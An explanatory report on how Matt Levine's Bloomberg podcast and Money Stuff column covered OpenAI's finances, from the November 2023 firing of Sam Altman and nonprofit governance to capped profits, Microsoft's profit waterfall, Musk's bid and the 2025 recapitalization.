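# Money Stuff: The Podcast on OpenAI and AI Finance

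## The podcast, the column and their coverage of AI

*Money Stuff: The Podcast* is a weekly Bloomberg show about finance. Matt Levine, who writes the newsletter *Money Stuff* for Bloomberg Opinion, hosts it with Katie Greifeld, a reporter and television host at Bloomberg News. Bloomberg describes the show on Apple Podcasts as the newsletter's "audio companion".

Levine writes about whatever Wall Street is arguing over, which in recent years has often meant AI companies, especially OpenAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015. It later took billions of dollars from investors while the charity stayed in control, and for a time it capped their returns. Lawyers and bankers had few precedents for this structure, and some basic financial questions, such as who is in charge and who gets the profits, had unusual answers.

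The newsletter (from here on, the column) is several years older than the podcast, and Levine had worked out much of his thinking about OpenAI there before he had a show. The column and the two hosts' on-air discussions are therefore separate evidence, even where they cover the same subject.

### Launch and format

The show began in spring 2024. ivy.fm's *Podcasts about money stuff*, a page in a podcast directory, lists a two-minute trailer on the show's own feed on 27 March 2024. On 13 April Bloomberg ran a trailer, *Introducing Money Stuff* (2024), on the feed of Odd Lots, its established podcast on markets and economics. Accounts that put the launch in 2023 are a year early. The date matters because the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, before the podcast existed, so Levine covered that crisis in the column.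 He did discuss OpenAI on another Bloomberg podcast, Elon, Inc., before his own show started. ivy.fm lists his guest appearance there on 5 March 2024, when he talked about the lawsuit that Elon Musk had just filed against the company.

Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* (2024) comes out weekly, normally on Fridays. By May 2026 it had 101 episodes, totalling roughly 55 hours, with a median length of 31 minutes. Bloomberg released 35 of them in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 17 in the first months of 2026. In a typical episode the hosts discuss several stories from the week's financial news. Occasionally they answer listeners' questions instead, in what they call a mailbag episode, or interview a guest. The interviews run longer. The first guest, in October 2024, was John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

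As of 23 October 2026, Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* podcast had 120 episodes. Greifeld did not appear in that month's four episodes. Mary Childs co-hosted two, and Levine interviewed guests alone in the other two.

### The hosts and a sponsor

Levine came to journalism late. He studied classics at Harvard, taught high school Latin, went to Yale Law School, and then worked on mergers and acquisitions at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. He also clerked for a federal appeals court. He then spent four years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, designing and selling equity derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on the price of a company's shares. In *Transcript*, a radio interview with Levine, Ritholtz (2024) called his combination of attorney and derivatives specialist unusual. Levine began writing for the finance site Dealbreaker in 2011 and moved to Bloomberg in 2013. The column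 comes out every weekday and had around 300,000 subscribers at the start of 2024.

Levine's earlier jobs in corporate law and derivatives both bear on OpenAI. Corporate lawyers handle questions such as who may dismiss a chief executive and on what grounds, and derivatives desks design products like investments with capped returns.

Greifeld covers the daily markets for Bloomberg News and presents the Bloomberg television program ETF IQ with Scarlet Fu and Eric Balchunas. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, holds a basket of assets, and its shares trade on a stock exchange throughout the day, like those of a company. ETFs come up constantly on the podcast, and one 2024 episode is titled "Technically a Horse: ETF, ETF, ETF".

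At least one episode from the show's first months had a sponsor from the industry that the hosts cover. The transcript of Bloomberg's *Don't Hate the Player* (19 July 2024) opens with an advertisement for Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm that lends to and buys companies. In February 2025 the hosts discussed an ETF of private loans that Apollo had launched with State Street. The published descriptions and the opening of that transcript don't show whether the advertising affected what anyone said.

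### The episodes on AI

Bloomberg publishes a description of each episode, usually a single sentence listing the topics. The table shows the episodes whose descriptions include AI or an AI company, with only the relevant topics.

| Date | Episode | Topics related to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Sept 2024 | Money Has No Meaning | Nonprofits, capped profits and for-profits; chatbot brokers; chatbot ETFs |
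| 31 Jan 2025 | A Lineless World | The DeepSeek shock; AI and GDP |
| 14 Feb 2025 | Bespokeness | The fight over OpenAI |
| 28 Mar 2025 | Land Rich | OpenAI's lack of stock volatility |
| 4 Apr 2025 | Finders Keepers | The value of X and xAI, and their synergies |
| 9 May 2025 | A Broad Church | OpenAI's restructuring; Altman's incentives |
| 14 Nov 2025 | Mouth Noises | The AI Ph.D. pipeline |
| 12 Dec 2025 | Best and Final | Data centers in orbit; technology companies' capital spending |
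| 9 Jan 2026 | Embarrassment of Something | Shareholder voting by AI |
| 30 Jan 2026 | Elevated Shepherd's Pie | Merger talks between SpaceX and xAI |
| 6 Feb 2026 | Impaled on the Obelisk | The SpaceX/xAI merger; AI disruption |
| 27 Mar 2026 | Also Sticky | AI and jobs, including those of podcasters and fund managers |
| 10 Apr 2026 | Humiliation Ritual | Grok for bankers |
| Mid-2026 | (title not given) | Enterprise AI; Robinhood's AI agents |
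| 2 Oct 2026 | Reintegration With the Default World | "Agentic bank runs"; securities-fraud liability for destroying humanity |
| 9 Oct 2026 | Jeremy Maletz | Credit derivatives on data centers |

OpenAI dominates the early part of the table. The September 2024 episode, which discussed nonprofits and capped profits, is the only one listed with AI in nearly every topic. Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* returned to OpenAI three times in the first half of 2025. In the same months it also covered DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable model set off a sharp fall in technology shares, and xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and which he combined with his social network X.

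From November 2025 the hosts talked more about how AI affects the rest of finance. In January 2026 Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* had an item on software that decides how to vote investors' shares at company meetings, and by March Bloomberg was listing a discussion of AI taking everyone's jobs. The mid-2026 entry comes from a notice in the column that gives the topics of that week's episode but not its title or date.

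Some entries are jokes that contain an idea. Liability for destroying humanity, from Bloomberg's October 2026 listing, is an extreme case of a recurring theme on the show. American shareholders can sue a company for misleading them, so almost any kind of bad conduct can lead to a complaint that the company hid it from investors. In December 2024 the hosts asked whether corporate diversity programs are securities fraud, and a year later they discussed securities-fraud lawsuits over exploding rockets.

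AI comes up in at least 16 of 120 episodes, or about 13 percent. This is a minimum because the directories' listings have gaps covering most of April to August 2024, mid-May to October 2025, and mid-April to late September 2026. For the last of these periods, the directories give only five titles without descriptions, and the column adds two undated notices. Together the directories and notices describe 64 episodes, including three re-runs, and AI comes up in a quarter of them. It usually takes up a small part of the half hour. On 10 April 2026, for example, "Grok for bankers" was one of fourteen topics. Only four descriptions mention OpenAI by name, while more than twenty mention ETFs. The count excludes a few passing mentions, such as a 2024 item on robots that make fake songs for streaming revenue and two interviews with quantitative investors that touched on AI or machine learning.

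In October 2025, OpenAI was signing very large contracts with chip companies, and Levine was writing about them. ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Matt Levine* includes a 14 October episode of another show, Techmeme Ride Home, that discussed his column "OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals". Levine and Greifeld very likely talked about those deals on their own podcast too, but no episode description from that month is available to confirm it.

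### What the record can show

An episode description gives the date and topic of a conversation and little else. For example, the description for 9 May 2025 shows that the hosts discussed "Sam Altman's incentives", but not whether they thought those incentives were good or bad, which host made which point, or how long they spent on the subject.

Transcripts would settle such questions. The feed of Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* includes them, according to the directory Podnews, and copies of a few are on the open web. Software evidently produced at least some of them, so they need to be read with care. The transcript of the trailer on the feed of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* renders that show's name as "Authoughts" and the surname of its host Joe Weisenthal as "Why isn't thal". A quotation from such a transcript could easily misstate what someone said or attribute one host's words to the other.

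Levine sets out his arguments at length in the column, so it is the better source for his reasoning. Greifeld does not write the column, so it is not a source for her reasoning. It is reasonable to guess that Levine says on the podcast roughly what he wrote earlier that week, but this report attributes an argument from the column to the podcast only if a transcript shows that it was also made there.

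### Equity, valuation, AGI and charities

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. The company pays its workers, suppliers and lenders first, and whatever remains belongs to the shareholders. If a company's business is worth $100 million and it owes $40 million, its equity is worth $60 million. If the business grows to $150 million, the lenders still get $40 million and the equity is worth $110 million. If it shrinks to $30 million, the equity is worth nothing, but the shareholders don't have to cover the $10 million shortfall. Ordinary shareholders also elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In an interview for *How to Be a Better Human*, Levine used Apple to illustrate how a share of stock abstracts a vast, complicated mix of labor, design and manufacturing into a single thing that people can buy and sell.

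A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. When Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, Bloomberg put the company's valuation at $86 billion, though nobody had paid that amount. Buying one percent of a company for $860 million implies that valuation, whether or not anyone would buy the other 99 percent at the same price. When the investor's money goes into the company, the valuation after the deal includes that cash. If an investor puts in $10 billion for a tenth of the shares, the company is worth $100 billion after the deal and was worth $90 billion before it.

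The market revises this price every few seconds for a company listed on a stock exchange. A private company's shares trade only occasionally, so its valuation can stay the same for months and then jump. After an initial public offering, or IPO, in which a company first sells shares to the general public, the market reprices it continually too.

In either case, investors are paying for future profit, which is worth less today the further off it is. At a required return of 10 percent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 now, and $100 due in twenty years about $15. A company that loses money today can still have an enormous valuation, but only if its investors expect later profits large enough to make up for this discount.

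Several AI companies hope to earn such profits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. There is no settled test for AGI, and definitions vary between companies and contracts. The definition matters a great deal in a contract that changes who gets paid, or who holds which rights, once AGI arrives.

A charity has directors but no shareholders. It can earn a surplus, but it must spend that money on its stated purpose, and American law forbids it to pay the surplus out to insiders. A donor therefore gets nothing that could rise in value. Musk complained in 2024 that he had given money to what he believed was a philanthropic laboratory, and that it had then become Silicon Valley's hottest startup. As a donor, he had no shares to sell. Investors don't elect a charity's directors, whose duty is to its purpose, and state attorneys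 general can take the directors to court if they neglect that duty.

The law allows a charity to own or control an ordinary company. Investors in that company do not choose the directors who ultimately control it, and those directors may have to put the charity's purpose ahead of the investors' profit.

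## Nonprofit control, AI risk and the firing of Sam Altman

The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 were testing this kind of control, and most of them lost their seats within a week.

Three of the six members of the nonprofit parent's board worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave little further explanation.

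Investors spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. The directors instead hired a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Late on Sunday Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had committed $13 billion to it. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. By Wednesday 22 November he had his job again, under a mostly new board. That day Dunn (2023) wrote in *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests* that the episode had shown that the directors were not really in control of OpenAI.

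### The argument for a board that would destroy its own company

Levine followed the crisis in his column. On 21 November, in *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, he proposed forgetting the startup for a moment and thinking only about the charity, an approach he conceded was arguably silly.

Levine began with accountability. The staff answer to the board, but a charity has no shareholders, and he could think of nothing the directors answer to except, perhaps, their own consciences. The directors' main duties are to the mission.

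A charity's staff usually care about the mission more than its directors do, because they work on it all day, but they also depend on the charity for their income. Levine gives the example of a charity that feeds the homeless and has to decide whether to spend its next dollar on food or salaries. The directors have other jobs and can think about the mission alone, so part of their work is to watch for cases where the staff's interests conflict with it.

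OpenAI described its mission as building "safe and beneficial" AGI for humanity's benefit. Levine read this as a conditional instruction: build AGI if it is safe, and if it isn't, stop and destroy the work, however valuable the business. The employees' letter accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine's answer was "Yes!" He wrote that the board might have its facts wrong, but that in principle destroying an $86 billion business could be exactly what the charity was for.

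Levine wrote that making such a decision was "the board's job because it can't be the staff's job." The staff were too conflicted to destroy their own work. To be first to AGI, OpenAI had to hire brilliant and driven people, who would tend to be keener on AI than the mission called for. It could have hired people who were terrified of AGI, but they probably wouldn't have been the first to build it. The staff also held shares in the business, which they were about to sell at the $86 billion valuation.

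This argument shows only who should have the power to shut OpenAI down, and that they could use it properly. It gives no reason to believe that OpenAI's AI was dangerous, and Levine didn't claim it did. Having no money at stake made the directors disinterested but not well informed. They were "outside kibbitzers", while the employees knew what they were talking about, so Levine would bet on the employees to be right about the facts.

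His other doubt, raised in a parenthesis, was that competitors would "gleefully hire the staff". This may be the more damaging of the two. Even if the directors were right that OpenAI was close to building something dangerous, closing it would serve the mission only if that reduced the danger. If the staff went on to build the same thing at a company with no duty to stop, the board would have destroyed the charity's main asset without making the world safer.

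### Why legal control was not enough

On paper, the board's position was very strong. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the chain of control. The charity owned a small company that, as general partner, managed the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their stakes. The same company managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft had a minority stake. Investors in the partnership had signed an agreement that put the charity's board in charge.

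The directors controlled some legal entities. *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quotes Levine's column of 20 November, in which he observed that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none. "But they have the money", he added. The directors could technically keep running OpenAI forever, but if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft, Levine asked, "then what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

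Threats to resign are often bluffs because people lose a lot by quitting. An OpenAI researcher who left alone would have lost her colleagues and her access to the company's models. Nadella's offer would have spared her much of that loss, because he was offering jobs to the whole group and Microsoft already had the technology. According to *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote for Stratechery that same Monday, Microsoft held a perpetual license to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, including the source code and the trained models. The staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft. The directors would have kept ChatGPT, but they would have had hardly anyone to run it and would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

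Thompson agreed with Levine that the board was doing its job. Its charter didn't require it to make money, and the directors were entitled to fire Altman if they thought he was failing the mission. But Thompson argued that they had no leverage because OpenAI lacked the capital to be independent of Microsoft. He blamed the nonprofit form itself and said it was a myth that a company could be well organized as anything other than a for-profit business. Levine saw a standard problem of nonprofit governance in a very strange setting.

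Thompson's explanation of why the board lost is convincing, but his remedy is less so, at least for anyone who cares about the safety condition. A for-profit OpenAI with plenty of its own money could have stood up to Microsoft, but its directors would have owed duties to shareholders, who would have objected to closing a profitable business as a precaution. Thompson also thought one could argue that Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI for $0, but that argument was out of date two days later, when Altman was back at OpenAI.

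The law professor Katharina Pistor (2023) attributed the board's defeat to capital, writing in *In AI, capital wins again* that a small nonprofit with a few well-intentioned directors "never stood a chance". Her explanation is correct but incomplete, because the threat that defeated the board came from employees. Unusually, these employees owned part of the business and had an offer from a rich company to hire them, so labor and capital were on the same side in this dispute.

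In June 2023, Altman described the board as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) pairs that remark with a reply from the philosopher Toby Ord: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad".

In a follow-up column, excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*, Levine noted that OpenAI's valuation had gone from $86 billion to apparently zero and back in about ten days. He suggested that the company might now be worth less than before, because investors had seen how fragile it was, or more, because they had always considered the nonprofit's power a flaw and Altman had just won. The second possibility is uncomfortable for the charity, since it means that a weaker safeguard makes the shares more valuable.

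### What the directors were worried about

In the column, Levine imagined a board telling its researchers that their cutting edge was "too cutting". The Guardian relayed a Reuters story at the time that some researchers had written to the directors before the firing to warn them about Q*, a model that could solve basic mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. The directors' own later accounts mostly concern other issues.

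Toner gave her account in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. As Fortune (2024) reported, she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She said the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She repeated the core of this under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, attributing the firing to "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight rather than to a single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that described a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected these descriptions on the witness stand.

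If this is what moved the directors, they didn't need to believe that any model was dangerous. Somebody has to check whether the condition in the mission is met, and part-time outsiders depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. If they can't trust what he tells them, they can't do the job Levine described. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the tax scholar Aprill and co-authors who specialize in nonprofit law, takes a similar view. It says that the directors seemed worried that they were becoming less able to supervise Altman, and that if so they were acting responsibly. It also discounts the employees' letter, which "may have meant more" from people with no interest in cashing in on the valuation.

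Whether Altman's conduct was bad enough to justify firing him is harder to settle. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that the board heard about ChatGPT on Twitter but doubts that this amounts to misconduct, because the underlying model had been public since March 2022 and nobody expected the product to be such a hit. The charge would be serious if Altman had broken a clear rule about what to report, but no such rule has come to light. The trial didn't resolve the matter either, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn to profit, not the firing. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed those claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI.

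Sutskever does not fit neatly into Levine's division between disinterested directors and conflicted staff, because he was both a director and a member of staff. He voted to fire Altman, then signed the letter asking for him back, to keep the company from being destroyed. By May 2026 he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He has denied under oath that he was worried about his equity the weekend after the firing. He has also said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that November 2023 was definitely not one of them. This is close to Levine's position that the principle was sound and the staff were probably right about the facts.

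Aprill and her co-authors quote the purposes in the charity's certificate of incorporation, which are to research, develop and distribute AI technology that "will benefit the public". Those purposes do not include the word "safe", but the operating agreement of the for-profit subsidiary, quoted by Stratechery, puts the mission of safe AGI ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Levine's conditional reading is therefore reasonable, but it is an interpretation, and a director who wanted to keep building could have cited the certificate.

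The directors also could not simply have destroyed the whole organization. Dissolving the charity or rewriting its purposes would typically have required them to notify regulators, and any assets left after paying its debts would have had to go to another charity or to a government. They did not have to meet these requirements to fire the chief executive and accept that the business might collapse as a result.

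### Extinction as a contract term and a risk factor

Levine is funniest about AI when he examines the paperwork behind some enormous event. In a hypothetical from his 20 November column, quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), OpenAI succeeds completely. The investors wail and gnash their teeth, but they have no legal recourse because they agreed to the terms. The board cuts them a check for their capped return, says "bye", and goes back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. The AI solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs any Microsoft products, and "capitalism came to an end".

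The joke works because it follows the contracts. Investors had accepted a limit on their profits and a board with no duty to maximize them, and Levine describes the day the board enforces those terms. Most coverage of that weekend treated the investors as victims of a coup.

In June 2024 he made a different joke about control. He wrote, in a passage that Willison also saved, that OpenAI was founded to build AGI safely, away from commercial pressure, and that "every once in a while it shoots out a new AI firm" to build AGI safely, away from the commercial pressure at OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, fits the description. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded it, and by May 2026 both companies were moving toward stock market listings.

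Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's IPO filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, they could do so under the company's own rules, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

Levine also tends to treat AI danger as something that companies must disclose. In May 2023, after ChatGPT had begun to hurt some businesses, he wrote in the column that it would be unfair to sue a company for not foreseeing this. He added, "But now everyone is on notice!" and wrote that a company that failed to warn its shareholders and then suffered was "gonna get sued". This argument returns to his securities-fraud theme, and a company's obvious defense is to warn shareholders about everything.

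Levine was still writing about this theme in 2026. His column of 11 February, *The AI Whateverpocalypse Trade* (Levine, 2026), opens with a business plan in which Altman releases an AI tool for some line of work, goes on financial television, and smirks ruefully when the presenter asks whether it will put financial advisers out of business. "AI disruption" had been a topic on the podcast five days earlier, and in October the hosts' list of topics included securities-fraud liability for destroying humanity. No transcript of either episode is available, so the reasoning described here comes from the column.

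In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered mock risk factors for an AI company's IPO, including that there was "no guarantee" its products would not bring about the collapse of civilization. Anthropic's actual filing became public the next month, with more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that they include "existential risks to humanity". They also include a warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace the directors.

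A disclosure of this kind protects the company and informs its investors, but it does much less for everyone else. Chakravorti (2026) makes this complaint in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* and wants a second prospectus covering the risks to the public. A person who never bought a share can't sue for securities fraud, however badly things turn out. Lawyers also advise companies to list every danger they can think of, so readers can infer very little about how likely extinction is from its being listed.

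Levine's framing has the same gap. He can explain who has the authority to stop a dangerous project and who gets sued if nobody mentioned the danger, but both explanations hold whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million. That difference mattered a great deal to the directors in November 2023. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 percent or higher. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and they don't show that OpenAI's models were unsafe in 2023. But they make it harder to dismiss the directors' worry as one held only by a few eccentric outsiders.

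## Capped profits and the conversion of OpenAI

The investors whom the board could overrule in 2023 had also accepted a limit on their profits. In 2019, OpenAI set up what Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) calls a "hybrid capped profit" structure, under which some early investors could make at most 100 times their money and the nonprofit parent would get the excess. According to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, the cap was meant to send most of the gains from a transformative AI to humanity instead of to investors. No American law creates a "capped-profit company", so OpenAI wrote the limit into contracts called profit participation units, which the essay describes as a weird hybrid of stock and bond. An investor's return was limited, as a bondholder's is, but she might receive nothing, as a shareholder might.

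The cap let investors earn up to a hundred times their money, a return almost any investor would be happy with. It mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable businesses in history, but that was more or less what the company planned.

OpenAI also warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI. Besides the usual risk of losing their money, investors faced the risk that they might make a profit and find it worthless. Levine, a former derivatives banker, loved the warning. He wrote in his 21 October column, *Money Stuff: Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), that he felt physical pain at never having told a client the same thing about a derivative.

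The podcast had covered the subject a few weeks earlier, in a half-hour episode called "Money Has No Meaning", which Bloomberg released on 27 September 2024. The hosts discussed "nonprofits, capped-profits, for-profits", along with chatbot brokers and biblically responsible investing. The title looks like an allusion to OpenAI's warning, but this is a guess made without a transcript.

### The waterfall

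OpenAI was then planning to become an ordinary for-profit company, which meant replacing its unusual contracts with shares and deciding how many shares each contract was worth. Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion, held the biggest contract.

Levine's column took the terms from the *Wall Street Journal*. They form a waterfall, a rule that divides profits in successive layers with different shares in each:

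- Microsoft gets none of the first $194 million, which goes to earlier investors.
- It gets 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion. Early investors and employees get the rest.
- It then gets 49 percent until it reaches its cap. Employees get 41 percent of this layer, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent.
- Above the cap, the nonprofit gets everything.

Levine did not know what Microsoft's profit cap was. He doubted that it was 100 times the investment, or about $1.4 trillion. For illustration, he assumed it was ten times, or $137.5 billion.

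If OpenAI's lifetime profits are $10 billion, Microsoft gets nothing from the first $194 million and 75 percent of the remaining $9.8 billion. That is $7.35 billion, or 73.5 percent of the total. If profits are $157 billion, Microsoft gets $13 billion from the second layer and 49 percent of the $139.5 billion in the third layer, or $68.4 billion. Its total is about $81.3 billion, or 51.8 percent. Microsoft reaches the assumed cap of $137.5 billion when OpenAI's profits reach about $272 billion. Its percentage then falls as profits grow, to 13.75 percent at $1 trillion.

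| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft gets | Microsoft's share | Nonprofit gets | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.6 billion | 60% | nothing | 0% |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% | nothing | 0% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% | $2.8 billion | 1.8% |
| $500 billion | $137.5 billion | 27.5% | $233 billion | 46.7% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% | $733 billion | 73.3% |

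Microsoft's figures are Levine's, except at $500 billion. That row and the nonprofit's columns are this report's own arithmetic on his assumptions.

Levine treated OpenAI's recent $157 billion valuation as the market's rough forecast of its profits and calculated a 51.8 percent share for Microsoft. The companies had hired banks to do a more sophisticated analysis. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, had an incentive to forecast modest profits, because Microsoft would then be entitled to about 75 percent of them and should get about 75 percent of the stock. If profits were going to be enormous, as Goldman Sachs had an incentive to argue for OpenAI, Microsoft should be happy with 10 percent. Levine assumed that Goldman would put the line about money after AGI on the first page of its presentation.

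Goldman could instead have argued that OpenAI would never earn more than $194 million, since Microsoft would get nothing in that case too. Levine thought this would be a harder argument to make, and it would have been awkward for a company that was raising billions of dollars at the time.

Levine's method also moves loosely between a valuation, which averages over possible futures, and a single total of profits, as he admitted in a footnote. The difference can be large for a waterfall. If OpenAI has an even chance of making $1 trillion or nothing, its average profit is $500 billion. Microsoft gets $137.5 billion half the time, for an average of about $69 billion, or 13.75 percent of the average profit. Putting $500 billion straight into the waterfall gives Microsoft 27.5 percent, twice as much. The nonprofit's average claim is $367 billion, compared with $233 billion under the straight calculation.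 A wider range of outcomes therefore makes a capped claim worth less and the claim on profits above the cap worth more.

OpenAI could have become a for-profit company and kept the waterfall. Levine objected that this would make its stock harder to sell, because future shareholders would have to value Microsoft's claim before they could value their own. He also expected antitrust worries to limit Microsoft's stake, and guessed that if its bankers calculated 54 percent, they would round it to 49. Bloomberg's description of the podcast released that Friday, 25 October, does not mention OpenAI.

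### Musk's bid for the charity

Microsoft had Morgan Stanley to argue for a larger stake, but the nonprofit was in a weaker position. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, pointed out that the charity's original employees had moved to the for-profit side, leaving "not a lot of people standing up for that nonprofit."

In February 2025, Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (O'Brien, 2025), Musk bid with his company xAI and a group of investment firms, and his lawyer said they wanted to turn OpenAI back into a charitable research lab. Altman turned him down on X and offered to buy Twitter from him for $9.74 billion.

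Since a charity has no shares to buy, Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* interpreted the bid as an offer for the nonprofit's assets, meaning control of the business and all profits above the caps. In Levine's illustrative waterfall, the nonprofit's share of profits would be under $3 billion if OpenAI made $157 billion. OpenAI would need to make about $364 billion for that share to match Musk's offer. Taking the bid seriously therefore meant expecting enormous profits or placing a very high value on control.

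Levine (2025), in *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI*, compared the offer with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors had considered only whether shareholders could get more money some other way. Levine wrote "Man: I do not know!" about whether a charity's directors must ask the same question, in a passage that the newsletter *Elon bids to buy OpenAI, AI in Paris, DOGE, Gelephu* quotes. He thought the idea sounded "completely incoherent" when put that way, since a charity generally has no duty to maximize its valuation, but he also saw "something extremely clever here".

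OpenAI's managers wanted the nonprofit to give up control in return for stock, and the charity had to get fair value. The public offer of $97.4 billion was probably clever because it would have made a much lower figure hard to defend to a state attorney general. Chan Loui said in *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party* that most people saw the offer as a game of chess, meant to bring OpenAI up to about $100 billion so that any conversion "won't be on the cheap".

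Her other objection was that the nonprofit would lose its position in the middle of the company, which she told 80,000 Hours let it make sure the work was safe. A charity that merely gave out grants would not have that position, and a higher price would not make up for the loss. "It's not a numerical amount," she said. This makes the directors' refusal to sell easier to defend, because a board that believes in its mission can reasonably turn down any price for the power to carry it out. The same reasoning, though, should have made the board reluctant to sell to Altman too.

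The podcast discussed "the fighting over OpenAI" that Friday, 14 February, and Bloomberg lists it first among the episode's four topics. The list does not mention Musk or his offer, but given the date, the fighting was almost certainly over that offer.

### Keeping control and dropping the caps

In May 2025 OpenAI decided that its nonprofit would keep control after all, but the profit caps would go. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world with many AGI companies. OpenAI would move to a normal structure in which everyone had stock.

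This is an odd argument for removing a cap. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits ordinary, the company never reaches its caps, so they cost investors nothing. Investors would pay to remove them only if they thought OpenAI might become dominant anyway. Levine's practical argument, that normal stock is easier to value and sell, is better. Existing investors also applied pressure. Obsolete noted that those in the last two funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to take back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

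Levine's column of 6 May 2025, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, began with what he called his "dumb simple model" of the company's structure. He noted that until recently OpenAI had capped every investor's claim on its future profits.

Three days later the podcast discussed the restructuring and "Sam Altman's incentives", though the rest of the episode was mostly about Warren Buffett's retirement. Altman's outside investments have since drawn criticism. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of the company's governance, puts his personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

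### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received stock and a right to more shares if the company's valuation reached a milestone. *Built to benefit everyone*, by the board's chair (Taylor, 2025), valued the stock at about $130 billion.

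Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent of the company, which implies a valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that this access now covered AGI models, once an independent panel had verified them. Microsoft's earlier license had not covered AGI.

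At $500 billion, the waterfall gives Microsoft 27.5 percent, close to its actual stake of 27 percent. This report calculated that figure using a cap that Levine had made up for illustration a year earlier, so the match is not evidence of how the two companies set the stake. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the same calculation gives Microsoft about 50 percent. The 27 percent also reflects dilution, because OpenAI had been selling new shares to other investors. The companies' joint statement, which Siegler quotes, put Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent before the recent funding rounds. That is probably closer to what the negotiators agreed on, and it corresponds to total profits of about $423 billion in Levine's waterfall.

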